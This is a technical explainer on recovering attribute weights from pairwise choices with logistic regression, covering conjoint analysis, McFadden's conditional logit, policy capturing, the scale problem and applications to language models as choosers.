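# Estimating the attribute weights behind a chooser's decisions with logistic regression, and applying the method to language models

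## What attribute weights are and how they came to be inferred from choices

An attribute weight is a number for how much one feature of an option counts when a person or a language model chooses between options. Researchers can ask the chooser for these weights or estimate them from the chooser's decisions. Market researchers call the second approach conjoint analysis, economists call it discrete choice modelling, and psychologists call it policy capturing or judgement analysis. When each question offers two options, researchers usually use logistic regression, which they now apply to language models as well as to people.

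Take someone looking for a flat who cares about low rent, size and quiet. The flats on offer cost between 900 and 1,300 a month, measure between 40 and 80 square metres, and face anything from a busy road to a courtyard. Put each feature on a scale from 0 (the worst on offer) to 1 (the best), and suppose that the chooser gives low rent a weight of 4, size a weight of 2 and quiet a weight of 1. Two flats come up:

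| | Flat A | Flat B |
|---|---|---|
| Rent a month | 1,000 (0.75) | 1,200 (0.25) |
| Size | 50 m² (0.25) | 80 m² (1) |
| Quiet | busy road (0) | courtyard (1) |
| Weighted sum | 3 + 0.5 + 0 = 3.5 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |

The chooser takes flat B even though flat A is better on the feature that matters most, because flat B's extra space and quiet together outweigh saving 200 a month.

Rent, size and quiet are attributes, and "1,000 a month" is a level of the rent attribute. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026), a paper on software for conjoint studies, defines attributes as the dimensions on which options vary and levels as the values they can take. A whole flat, with one level for each attribute, is a profile. The rule in the table is compensatory, meaning that enough of one attribute can make up for too little of another. Many sensible rules are not compensatory, such as the lexicographic rule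 of always taking the cheaper flat and looking at size only when the rents are equal. Someone following that rule would have taken flat A.

A researcher who does not know the weights sees only the answer, "B", and can infer that half the weight on rent is smaller than three quarters of the weight on size plus the whole weight on quiet. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 satisfy that condition, but so do 1, 1 and 1. The researcher then offers the cheapest, smallest and noisiest flat against the most expensive, largest and quietest one. This chooser takes the cheap flat, by 4 to 3, so the weight on rent must exceed the other two combined, which rules out equal weights. Each further trade-off narrows the range of possible weights. A question in which one flat is cheaper, larger and quieter adds almost nothing, since any positive weights predict the answer. Regression combines the evidence from hundreds of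 questions and, unlike a list of inequalities, can handle a chooser who sometimes gives contradictory answers.

Researchers who estimate weights in this way call them recovered weights, to distinguish them from reported weights, which they get by asking the chooser how much each attribute matters. For example, Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, had judges divide 100 points among the pieces of information they were given, according to how much they thought each one mattered. The two sets of weights can differ, and much of the interest in the method comes from the cases where they do.

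### From measurement theory to market research

The word "conjoint" comes from a problem in measurement theory. Physicists can measure length by laying rods end to end, and mass by putting several objects in one pan of a balance. Preferences can't be combined this way. In 1964 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that measurement doesn't require such an operation. The economist Gérard Debreu had independently reached the same theory a few years earlier. Luce (1965) pointed out that the construction relies on a trade-off between two independent components.

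With flats, the method would work roughly as follows. The researcher finds the saving in rent for which the chooser would just accept 40 square metres instead of 60, which is 100 a month with the weights above. The researcher then finds the saving that would just make up for having 60 square metres instead of 80. If that is also 100, the two steps in size are worth the same to the chooser, and the researcher has a scale for size with equal units, using only the chooser's ranking of whole flats. The method requires that a simple sum of the values of rent and size can reproduce the rankings, which is impossible if the value of a lower rent depends on how large the flat is.

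Just before 1970, marketing professor Paul Green saw that the theory might help explain how buyers make complicated purchases, according to *A short history of conjoint analysis* in Quirk's, a market research magazine. He and Vithala Rao published the idea in 1971. Green (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled that paper as a first attempt to see what conjoint techniques could do for measuring preferences in marketing. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (Xuan, Hwang and Lee, 2026) traces the method's picture of the buyer to the economic theory of Kelvin Lancaster, in which consumers get utility from a product's attributes rather than from the product itself. A product is then a bundle of attribute levels, each with its own "part-worth", and the buyer chooses the product whose part-worths have the largest sum. A later review by Green and Srinivasan, *Conjoint Analysis in Marketing*,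 described the approach as a major set of techniques for measuring buyers' trade-offs.

Early marketing studies mostly collected ratings. Respondents scored full profiles one at a time, and the analyst split the scores into part-worths. Xuan and colleagues give two reasons why this method became less common. First, the task was unlike shopping, where people choose between products and seldom score them individually. Second, the number of possible profiles grows rapidly as attributes are added (six attributes with four levels each make 4,096), and answers become less reliable as respondents tire. Jordan Louviere and George Woodworth proposed showing several profiles together and asking only which one the respondent would take. *From Prompts to Preferences* calls this method, known as choice-based conjoint or a discrete choice experiment, the standard form today.

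A choice between two flats shows only which one the respondent prefers, whereas scores of 7 and 3 also show how much better one is than the other. But with choices, the analyst no longer has to assume that a respondent's step from 3 to 4 means the same as the step from 6 to 7. Choices also needed different statistical methods, because the outcome is no longer a number on a scale. Economists had developed these methods while trying to forecast commuter traffic.

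### Random utility and the conditional logit

Around 1970, transport planners relied on gravity models, which divide a city into zones and make the traffic between two zones proportional to their size and inversely proportional to the travel time between them. Looking back in Access Magazine, the economist Daniel McFadden objected that these models discard survey information about individuals, such as whether a traveller has a car available. They were also of little use for studying a railway line that had not yet been built. He proposed modelling the individual traveller, who chooses either car or bus for a trip.

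Travellers' tastes differ, so even if self-interest fixes each person's choice, at any given fare some people take the train and others do not. Across the population, the probability of choosing the train depends on the attributes of the train, the bus and the car. McFadden drew on earlier work by L. L. Thurstone, Jacob Marschak and Luce to turn this idea into a model that analysts could estimate. *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (McFadden, 1972), a working paper later published in 1974, gave the model its name. The model scores each option as a weighted sum of its attributes plus a random part, and the larger the gap between the weighted sums, the closer the choice is to certain.

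Conjoint measurement had no such random part. A chooser who takes flat B on Monday and flat A on Tuesday breaks one of its axioms, but only adds noise to a logit model. Among McFadden's commuters, the noise came largely from differences between people. When one chooser answers many questions, it has to come from inattention, attributes that the researcher left out or, with a language model, the random draw that picks its next word.

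The first big test was BART, the rail system then under construction around San Francisco. McFadden's team surveyed travellers in 1972, ran a larger survey in 1973, and went back to the same people in 1975, when BART was running. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 per cent of work trips. The team forecast 6.3 per cent, and the actual figure was 6.2. McFadden adds that they were partly "right for the wrong reasons". The model overestimated how far people would walk to a station and how many would go on using the bus. A model can therefore forecast a total accurately even when parts of it are wrong, which matters to anyone who wants the weights themselves and not just the forecast.

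### Policy capturing, and Hoffman's warning

Psychologists arrived at a weighted sum through a staffing problem. In the 1950s, researchers at Lackland Air Force Base in Texas noticed that assigning people to jobs has the same mathematical form as planning shipments, a well-known problem in linear programming. To solve it, they needed a value for each person in each job, but everyone told them that nobody had such figures. They replied that if nobody knew the values, the Air Force could dismiss the counsellors who matched people to jobs and assign recruits at random, as Joe Ward, one of the group, recalls in the Brunswik Society's *Comments on the distinction between "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis"* (2022), a collection of messages from the 1990s. Since the counsellors were presumably doing better than that, the researchers set out to "capture" their policy by regression and use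 its predictions as the missing values.

The equation, as *Determinants of linear judgment* sets it out, is

$$Y_s = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_{s,j} X_j + \varepsilon_s$$

where $Y_s$ is the judgement of person $s$, the $X_j$ are the $k$ cues that the person saw, the $\beta_{s,j}$ are the weights and $\varepsilon_s$ is whatever the weighted sum misses. Many authors used "policy capturing" and "judgement analysis" as synonyms. Tom Stewart and Ray Cooksey, in the same Brunswik Society collection, reserve the second term for work that also studies the environment in which the judge operates and uses familiar, representative cases. By that usage a regression on invented flats is policy capturing.

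Weighted sums matched people's judgements more closely than many clinicians would have liked. For one of the judges in Hoffman's paper, who estimated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information, a weighted sum correlated at .948 with the judgements, about as high as the judge's own consistency on a second round allowed. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, studied 29 clinical psychologists who had rated 861 patients as more psychotic or more neurotic from the 11 scales of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Weighted sums correlated on average at .77 with the psychologists' ratings, although clinical lore held that the task required reading the whole pattern of a profile. They also correlated slightly better with the patients' actual diagnoses than the ratings they were derived from (.31 versus .28), because a formula applies the same weights every time.

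None of this shows that the psychologists were adding up weighted scores. Goldberg himself thought such models were probably somewhat inappropriate for explaining how clinicians combine cues. Hoffman had explained why ten years earlier. If $X + Y$ predicts a judge's ratings with 95 per cent accuracy, then so does $\sqrt{X^2 + Y^2 + 2XY}$, because the two are equal for positive values, even though calculating the second involves squaring and taking roots. Hoffman compared this to calcite and aragonite, which have the same chemical formula but different crystals. He borrowed the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy for a model that reproduces judgements but leaves open what produced them.

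Hoffman did not think this should trouble anyone, since a scientific model has to predict well and lead to further tests but need not resemble anything inside the judge. That is reasonable if the aim is prediction. For someone who wants to know the rule, his example if anything understates the problem, because his two formulas agree on every case and give X and Y the same importance. The problem is harder when two rules really differ but happen to agree on the cases shown. If the researcher shows only flats with the best or worst level of each attribute, for example, the weighted sum and the lexicographic rule "rent first, then size, then quiet" pick the same flat in every possible pair, because 4 is more than 2 + 1 and 2 is more than 1. No number of such questions can distinguish the rules, but a single choice between flats A and B can, because their rents are middling.

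Hoffman's paper also contains a real case, "Psychologist D", who judged how sociable people were from eight personality scores. D reported that some scores counted only in pairs, and only when both were extreme. Hoffman built a model along those lines, with products of scores and extra emphasis on extreme values, and it correlated at .88 with D's judgements. A plain weighted sum correlated at .91. D's method may have been simpler than D believed, as Hoffman suggested while warning that this was a sample of one. Or D may have done roughly what D described, and a weighted sum may come close to it over ordinary profiles. The two correlations don't show which explanation is right.

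### Why the method suits language models

According to *Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025), a typical conjoint study of a single product needs hundreds of human respondents, costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. Respondents also tire as the questions go on, and they pay less attention or fall back on shortcuts. A language model can answer thousands of questions cheaply, and the researcher can put each one in a fresh conversation so that no answer affects the next. For *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues collected 5,000 decisions in this way from each of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, with 50 decisions in each of 100 settings, such as buying a condominium. They then estimated the attribute weights by logistic regression.

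The method is also attractive because it needs only the answers. Plunkett and colleagues note that the internal operations of these networks are by default opaque to humans. A researcher who cannot trace how a network arrives at "flat B" can still vary the rent and see how the answer changes. In this respect the language model is like the Air Force counsellor. Attribute weights are different from the "weights" of a neural network, which are the billions of internal numbers that training adjusts.

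Researchers have used the method for two purposes. Xuan and colleagues have language models stand in for customers, each model drawing on one Reddit user's past posts, and the recovered weights are good if they match the customers' own. Plunkett and colleagues study the language model's own choices, so the weights are good if they match whatever rule the model follows. This second standard is harder to apply because a regression will produce three weights from any set of choices between flats, even if the chooser worked down a list of attributes starting with rent, or tossed a coin.

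Plunkett and colleagues could check whether the recovered weights reflected the rule that produced the choices, because they had first trained the models on choices made with randomly generated weights and could compare the recovered weights with those. For preferences that a model has without such training, there are no known weights to compare against. Researchers then have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the recovered weights predict choices that were not used to fit the regression.

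## From a weighted sum to a logistic regression

McFadden's model adds a random part to each weighted sum, so the chooser who scored flat B at 4 and flat A at 3.5 will sometimes take A. If the random parts follow a particular distribution, the probability of each answer has the same form as in logistic regression.

### Deriving the formula

Let $x_{Ai}$ be flat A's level on attribute $i$ and $b_i$ the weight on that attribute. Economists call the weighted sum plus its random part the utility of the option:

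$$U_A = \sum_i b_i x_{Ai} + \varepsilon_A, \qquad U_B = \sum_i b_i x_{Bi} + \varepsilon_B$$

The chooser takes A when $U_A$ is larger than $U_B$, which happens when $\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A < v$, where

$$v = \sum_i b_i d_i, \qquad d_i = x_{Ai} - x_{Bi}$$

The model depends only on the differences between the flats' attributes, not on their levels. If both flats face a courtyard, quiet adds the same amount to each weighted sum and has no effect on the choice, so a researcher who showed only such pairs could never learn the weight on quiet. The model also assumes that raising both rents by 100 doesn't affect the choice. This may be wrong, since someone might care less about saving 100 when both flats are expensive.

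How often A wins depends on the distribution of the noise. The usual assumption is that $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$ are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a hump-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right, for which the chance of a value below $c$ is $\exp(-e^{-c})$. Heckman (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Models*, works out the probability in two steps. Suppose first that $\varepsilon_A$ has the value $c$. Then A wins if $\varepsilon_B$ is below $c + v$, which has probability $\exp(-e^{-(c+v)})$. The second step averages this over all values of $c$, giving each its density $e^{-c}\exp(-e^{-c})$. The substitution $t = e^{-c}$ makes the integral easy:

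$$P(A) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-c}\, e^{-e^{-c}}\, e^{-e^{-(c+v)}}\, dc = \int_0^{\infty} e^{-t(1+e^{-v})}\, dt = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v}}$$

Heckman also lets the noise on the two options have different averages. The gap between the averages adds a constant $b_0$ to $v$, and the full formula is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(b_0 + \sum_i b_i d_i)\right)}$$

Equivalently, the log odds, $\ln(P(A)/P(B))$, equal $b_0 + \sum_i b_i d_i$. This is an ordinary logistic regression in which the outcome is the choice between A and B and the predictors are the attribute differences.

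The constant $b_0$ is the position term. When two flats are identical, every $d_i$ is zero, so any preference for A must come from its label or its place on the page. The chooser then picks A half the time if $b_0 = 0$ and about 60 per cent of the time if $b_0 = 0.4$. The model needs only one such constant because, as the manual for the statistical software Stata explains, only relative differences among utilities matter. A bonus of 0.4 for A has the same effect as a penalty of 0.4 for B. If a researcher leaves $b_0$ out and A is the cheaper flat in most questions, a preference for A's label or position will look like a preference for low rent.

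Now take a new pair of flats and a chooser with weights of 4, 2 and 1, standard Gumbel noise and no position preference:

| | Flat A | Flat B | Difference | Weight × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent a month | 1,000 (0.75) | 1,100 (0.5) | 0.25 | 1 |
| Size | 50 m² (0.25) | 70 m² (0.75) | −0.5 | −1 |
| Quiet | side street (0.5) | busy road (0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The lower rent and smaller size cancel out, leaving the half point for quiet. The sum is therefore 0.5, and $P(A) = 1/(1+e^{-0.5})$, or about 0.62. In the first section's pair, B led by half a point, so this chooser would take B about 62 per cent of the time.

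### Logit and probit

With only two options, assuming normal noise instead of Gumbel noise barely changes choice probabilities near 0.5. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, writes the general binary model as $P(A) = F(\sum_i b_i d_i)$, where $F$ can be any cumulative distribution function. Normally distributed noise gives the probit model, in which $F$ is the cumulative normal curve. If the noise has the same variance in both models, the probability for the pair above is 0.61 under probit and 0.62 under logit.

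The logit and probit models differ more in the tails. Suppose one flat is the cheapest and quietest, another is the most expensive and noisiest, they are the same size, and their scores differ by 5 points. The chooser takes the worse flat about once in 150 questions under the logit model and about once in 340 under the probit. Careless answers to easy questions are less likely under the probit, so a few of them will pull its weights down further. Researchers mostly use the logit because its formula is simple and extends easily to more than two options.

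### How choices rank candidate weights

The formula calculates probabilities from weights, but the researcher needs to estimate the weights from the chooser's answers. The likelihood connects the two. It is the probability of the answers the chooser gave, under a given set of weights.

Suppose the researcher asks three questions ten times each. For the first section's pair the chooser takes B six times. For the new pair the chooser takes A six times. The third question sets the cheapest, smallest and noisiest flat against the most expensive, largest and quietest one, and the chooser takes the cheap flat seven times. For any candidate weights, the researcher computes the probability of each of the 30 answers and multiplies them together, or adds up their logarithms, which is easier to handle:

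| Candidate weights (rent, size, quiet) | B in first pair | A in new pair | Cheap flat in third pair | Log-likelihood of the 30 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.73 | −19.61 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −24.41 |
| 8, 4, 2 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 | −21.53 |
| 3.3, 1.7, 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | −19.57 |

Weights of 4, 2 and 1 make these answers about 120 times as probable as equal weights do. Equal weights fit poorly mainly because of the third question, where they imply a probability of only 0.27 for a flat that the chooser took seven times out of ten. Weights of 8, 4 and 2 have the right proportions but imply a more consistent chooser than this one. The weights in the last row maximize the likelihood. They reproduce the observed frequencies exactly, as expected with three weights and only three distinct questions, but their advantage over 4, 2 and 1 is far too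 small to distinguish the two sets with 30 answers.

Software searches for the weights that maximize the log-likelihood. McFadden notes that the logit model's log-likelihood is strictly concave, so it has no lower peak where the search could get stuck.

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) fitted this formula to the choices of eight set-ups of four families of language models. The models chose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software that differed on four attributes. Freedman and Toni gave the model each prompt three times and used the proportion of A answers as the outcome, much as in the example above. They included the constant $b_0$ and showed each pair with the labels both ways round. They call the product $b_i d_i$ the contribution of attribute $i$ to a choice. In the new pair of flats, the contributions are 1 for rent, −1 for size and 0.5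 for quiet.

### Turning levels into numbers

Before fitting the model, the researcher must assign a number to each level. Freedman and Toni coded low, medium and high as −1, 0 and 1, so the difference between two options on an attribute can range from −2 to 2. This coding needs only one coefficient per attribute, but it assumes that going from low to medium is worth as much as going from medium to high. The flat example relies on the same assumption, since every 10 square metres adds half a point.

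A chooser may well not value every extra square metre equally. Going from 40 to 60 square metres could be worth 1.6, and going from 60 to 80 only 0.4. To allow for this, the researcher picks a reference level, say 40, and estimates a separate coefficient for each other level. These coefficients are called part-worths in conjoint analysis. In this example, they are 1.6 for 60 square metres and 2 for 80, with the reference level fixed at 0. Each predictor is still a difference between the options, equal to 1 if only A has the level, −1 if only B has it and 0 otherwise.

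Attributes whose levels have no natural order need separate coefficients for their levels. In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) had two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, play a US immigration officer and choose between two applicants 10,000 times. The nine attributes included unordered ones such as country of origin and profession, and every level except the last of each attribute had its own coefficient. This also helped with previous trips to the United States, where a single coefficient would have obscured the effect of having once entered without authorisation. GPT-4 almost always turned down applicants with that record, while for GPT-3.5 it lowered the chance of admission by 34.7 per cent.

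An attribute with five levels needs four separate coefficients, so each is estimated from less data. Separate coefficients also complicate any conversion into money. *Willingness to Pay for Implementation of an Environmentally Friendly Pharmaceutical Policy*, a Finnish choice experiment, gives an example in which three price levels and three levels of another attribute produce four different estimates of what that other attribute is worth. The study therefore entered cost and waiting time as plain numbers and kept separate coefficients for the rest. Such mixtures are common. *Patient, Physician, and Caregiver Preferences for Lung Cancer Treatment*, a 2026 review of 18 choice experiments, found them in 11 and separate coefficients for every attribute in 6. McFadden's survey suggests a middle course, entering a curved function of the attribute, such as the logarithm of size. The model is still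 a logistic regression as long as each predictor is multiplied by its weight and the products are added.

The zero point for part-worths is a convention. In the flat example, rents of 900, 1,000, 1,100, 1,200 and 1,300 have part-worths of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 when the highest rent is the reference. Under effects coding, which *Valuing Acute Health Risks of Air Pollution in the Jinchuan Mining Area* explains, each coefficient measures the distance from the average level, so the same part-worths become 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. Choices depend only on the gaps between part-worths, which are the same in both versions. Readers of a coefficient table still need to know which coding the researcher used, because 0 means the worst rent in the first version and an average rent in the second.

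The units of each attribute are also a convention. The weight of 4 on rent covers the whole range from 900 to 1,300, which is 0.01 per unit of currency, and the weight of 2 on size is 0.05 per square metre. Size therefore has the larger coefficient in raw units, although the chooser and every predicted choice are the same. Dividing each attribute difference by its range makes each weight the effect of going from the worst level shown to the best. It also helps the software estimate the weights. *Identification of inferential parameters in the covariate-normalized linear conditional logit model* (2020) warns that large-valued attributes can produce infinite values during the search, and that very different units can slow it down.

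The weighted sum can also include interaction terms for cases where the value of one attribute depends on another. Suppose that quiet matters more in a large flat, where the chooser would also work from home. The researcher multiplies size by quiet within each flat and then takes the difference between the two products. In the new pair, the product is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 for A and 0.75 × 0 = 0 for B. With a weight of 1 on this term, the sum rises from 0.5 to 0.625 and $P(A)$ from 0.62 to 0.65.

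The order of the two operations matters because swapping the labels A and B reverses the sign of every attribute difference but leaves the product of two differences unchanged. A coefficient on such a product can therefore only favour whichever flat is labelled A. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) used such products in a study of 137,113 votes between pairs of chatbot answers on Compar:IA, a French government website. To test whether formatting features work in combination, for instance whether bold text counts for more in an answer with headings, it added the products of the differences in five features. None of the ten products was significant after correction for multiple tests. But voters showed no preference for either side (answer A won 49.94 per cent of the time), so those coefficients should be near zero whether or not bold and headings reinforce each other.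 The test therefore gives little support to the paper's decision to keep a plain weighted sum, though that decision may be right.

### More than two options

With three or more options, the chooser takes the one with the highest utility. Heckman extends the binary result by treating the choice as a contest between one option and the best of the rest. The largest of several independent Gumbel variables is itself a Gumbel variable, so the same integral applies. If $V_j$ is the weighted sum of option $j$, the result is

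$$P(i) = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}$$

This model is called the conditional logit. Strictly, "multinomial logit" refers to a model in which the predictors describe the chooser and the coefficients differ between options, but many authors use the two names interchangeably. A study of purchases can include the option of buying nothing. That option has a weighted sum of zero, which adds 1 to the denominator, as in the formula in *Agentic Economic Modeling*.

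The formula implies that the odds between two options depend only on those two:

$$\frac{P(i)}{P(j)} = e^{V_i - V_j}$$

Adding or removing a third option leaves the odds between the first two unchanged, a property called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It lets a researcher estimate the weights from existing options and then predict the share of a new one, as McFadden did for BART. But the predictions can be badly wrong when the new option closely resembles an existing one. Suppose a second flat, identical to flat B, becomes available in the same building. Someone who prefers A to B 62 per cent of the time should still choose A about 62 per cent of the time and divide the other 38 per cent between the two identical flats. The conditional logit instead keeps the odds of A against each of them at 1.65 to 1, which lowers the probability of A to 45 per cent. In McFadden's own example,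 a city paints half its buses another colour, and the model wrongly predicts that fewer people will travel by car.

The trouble comes from assuming independent noise. Whatever makes the chooser undervalue B today, such as a dislike of the street, will also affect its twin. *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice* (Hausman and Wise, 1978) called the property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed a probit model with correlated noise. Heckman shows that as the correlation between the twins' noise approaches 1, the probability of A returns to its value in the two-option case. Another remedy is the nested logit, which groups similar options. When every question in a study has two options, the property places no restriction on the results, which is one reason to prefer such questions. Researchers who offer more options can test whether it holds.

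### Scoring whole options with Bradley–Terry

The Bradley–Terry model, used in rankings of language models, is a close relative of this formula. It gives each item a single score $u$ and sets the probability that item $i$ beats item $j$ at $1/(1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)})$. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, using a term for the scores that meant "playing strengths". Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, point out that it is a logistic regression in which the predictors only identify the items: 1 for the first item, −1 for the second and 0 for all others. Adding a constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so analysts usually make the scores sum to zero.

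Fitting Bradley–Terry to the new pair of flats could show that A scores half a point more than B, but not that the half point comes from quiet. Bradley–Terry also could not score a flat that no one had compared with another. Five rents, five sizes and three noise levels make 75 possible flats, so it needs 74 free scores, whereas the weighted sum needs three weights. But Bradley–Terry assumes nothing about how attributes combine. Both models rule out cycles like the one in rock, paper, scissors. If the chooser takes A over B and B over C at least half the time, both models imply that A beats C at least as often as it beats B.

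Zilinskas and colleagues combined the two models. Their regression gave each of the 116 language models on Compar:IA its own score and added weights for differences in formatting between the two answers. This works because the same language model formats its answers differently from one question to the next. A flat's rent and size never vary, so a separate score for each flat would absorb everything that the weights could explain.

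Their results also show how much a weight depends on which other features are in the sum. They divided each formatting difference by its standard deviation, a measure of its typical size, instead of its range. When bold was the only feature in the regression, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 27 per cent higher odds of winning. That figure fell to 19 per cent with the four other formatting features included, and to 11 per cent with length and language added as well. Including the five formatting features also changed the scores, and Mistral's heavily formatted mistral-large-2512 fell from 3rd place to 24th.

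### Why weights and noise cannot be separated

The derivation took the noise to be standard Gumbel, but nothing in the choices fixes its size. Suppose that the noise is really $\sigma\varepsilon$, where $\sigma$ is larger for a more erratic chooser. A wins when

$$\sum_i b_i d_i > \sigma(\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A)$$

and dividing both sides by $\sigma$ gives

$$\sum_i \frac{b_i}{\sigma} d_i > \varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A$$

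This is the standard model with weights $b_i/\sigma$, and the regression can estimate only those ratios. A chooser with weights of 8, 4 and 2 and twice the noise gives each answer with the same probability as one with weights of 4, 2 and 1. Doubling all the weights has the same effect as halving the noise, and either change raises $P(A)$ for the new pair from 0.62 to 0.73. The 30 answers above fit weights of 4, 2 and 1 better than 8, 4 and 2 only because both rows of the table assumed the same noise.

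The factor $1/\sigma$ is the scale. Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* explains that as the noise grows without bound, every option becomes equally likely whatever the weights are, and that as the noise shrinks to zero, the option with the largest weighted sum is always chosen. Bierlaire adds that the scale exists even though we can't determine it from the data.

Software avoids the problem by fixing the variance of the noise. The logit convention sets the variance of each option's noise to $\pi^2/6$, about 1.6, which makes the coefficients larger by a factor of $\sqrt{1.6}$, or about 1.3, than a variance of 1 would, according to the documentation for SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*. Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, distinguishes this convention from the choice between logit and probit, which is a real assumption about the shape of the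 noise and can change the predictions.

By Gao's test, a quantity is meaningful if it stays the same under a change of convention. Choice probabilities and ratios of weights pass this test, since rent counts four times as much as quiet at any scale. Levels of utility fail it. In the new pair, A's weighted sum of 4 is 14 per cent higher than B's 3.5, but adding 10 points to every flat would cut the difference to 4 per cent without changing any choices. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) follow the same logic in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, a study of medical decisions in which language models could diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer. They fix the noise at 1 and report only ratios, such as the weight on missing a disease relative to the weight on a false alarm. A raw coefficient may be twice as large for one language model as for another only because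 the first model answers more consistently.

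## Choosing which quantity to report and compare

A researcher who has recovered weights of 4, 2 and 1 for low rent, size and quiet can report the result in several ways. Here are five for the same chooser, assuming that each flat has either the best or the worst level of each attribute:

| Quantity | Rent | Size | Quiet | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficient | 4 | 2 | 1 | How much does going from the worst level to the best raise the log odds? |
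| Ratio to quiet | 4 | 2 | 1 | How many times as much as quiet does the attribute count? |
| Willingness to pay | – | 200 a month | 100 a month | What rise in rent would cancel out the improvement? |
| Importance share | 57% | 29% | 14% | How large is the attribute's effect as a part of all the effects added together? |
| AMCE | 45 points | 21 points | 10 points | How much more often does the chooser take a flat if it has the best level and not the worst? |

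The average marginal component effect (AMCE) is the usual measure in political science. The quantities give the same ranking of attributes for a single chooser, but they can give contradictory results when a researcher compares two choosers.

### Which model puts more weight on a view?

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had language models choose hotel rooms for a user they knew nothing about. Each room had a city or harbour view, was on the 10th, 18th or 26th floor, and cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 a night. Rooms also differed in whether they came with access to the hotel club, wine and beer in the free minibar, a guest smartphone and a refundable booking. These attributes allow 480 different rooms, which the researchers paired at random, using each room once, to make 240 dilemmas. They set the temperature to 0, which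 removes most of the randomness from a model's answers.

They then fitted a separate logit model to the choices of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The coefficients below give the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in each attribute. The last column comes from Masiero, Heo and Pan, who asked people to make similar choices in a 2015 study of a Hong Kong hotel.

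| | Llama: coefficient | Llama: HK$ | GPT-4o: coefficient | GPT-4o: HK$ | Gemini: coefficient | Gemini: HK$ | People: HK$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 0.53 | 511 | 0.32 | 116 | 3.09 | 264 | 771 |
| One floor higher (HK$ columns) | 0.11 | 8 | 0.38 | 11 | 1.63 | 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1.94 | 1,874 | 3.72 | 1,349 | 9.94 | 849 | 437 |
| Wine and beer | 0.34 | 325 | 0.84 | 304 | 1.94 | 165 | 226 |
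| Smartphone | 1.33 | 1,287 | 1.04 | 377 | 1.50 | 128 | 164 |
| Refundable | 1.68 | 1,616 | 1.96 | 712 | 5.14 | 439 | 122 |
| Price | −1.17 | – | −3.12 | – | −13.25 | – | – |
| Position term (option B) | −1.98 | – | 0.12 | – | −2.42 | – | – |

Gemini's raw coefficient for the view is almost six times Llama's. Converted to money, the value of the view is nearly twice as high for Llama as for Gemini. The view's importance share, calculated from the same coefficients, is about 7 per cent for both models.

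The money values come from dividing the effect of the view by the effect of price. One standard deviation of price is about HK$566, and the difference between a city and a harbour view is two standard deviations. A harbour view therefore adds 2 × 0.53 = 1.06 to Llama's weighted sum, while each extra HK$566 in price subtracts 1.17, so the view is worth 1.06/1.17 × 566, or a little over HK$510. For Gemini, the same calculation gives 6.18/13.25 × 566, or about HK$264. Gemini's value is lower because its coefficient on the view is about 6 times Llama's, while its coefficient on price is about 11 times Llama's.

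The position terms can be misleading in the same way. Llama's and Gemini's are similar, at −1.98 and −2.42, but converting them into money shows that being listed first is worth about HK$960 a night to Llama and only about HK$100 to Gemini.

### Comparing coefficients between choosers

Noise in a chooser's decisions shrinks every coefficient, so two choosers with identical preferences can have different coefficients. Swait and Louviere (1993) pointed out in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models* that market researchers often overlooked this.

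A second person looking for a flat, with coefficients of 2, 1 and 0.5, may have the same weights as the first chooser and twice the noise. A third person has coefficients of 2, 2 and 1. No single factor turns the first chooser's 4, 2 and 1 into 2, 2 and 1, so their relative weights differ, but the coefficients can't show which weights differ. The third person may care half as much about rent as the first, with the same noise, or twice as much about size and quiet, with twice the noise.

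Swait and Louviere proposed a test that separates the two kinds of difference. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives' names influence stated choice outputs?*, set out the steps, which for two data sets and a plain logit model are:

1. Fit the model to each data set separately and add the two log-likelihoods to get $L_1$.
2. Fit one set of weights to both data sets together, but multiply every predictor in the second by a factor $\mu$. Try different values of $\mu$ and keep the one with the highest log-likelihood, $L_2$. If $2(L_1 - L_2)$ is large, the weights differ by more than a common factor.
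3. If it is not large, fit both data sets again with $\mu = 1$ to get $L_3$. If $2(L_2 - L_3)$ is large, the groups have the same relative weights but different amounts of noise.

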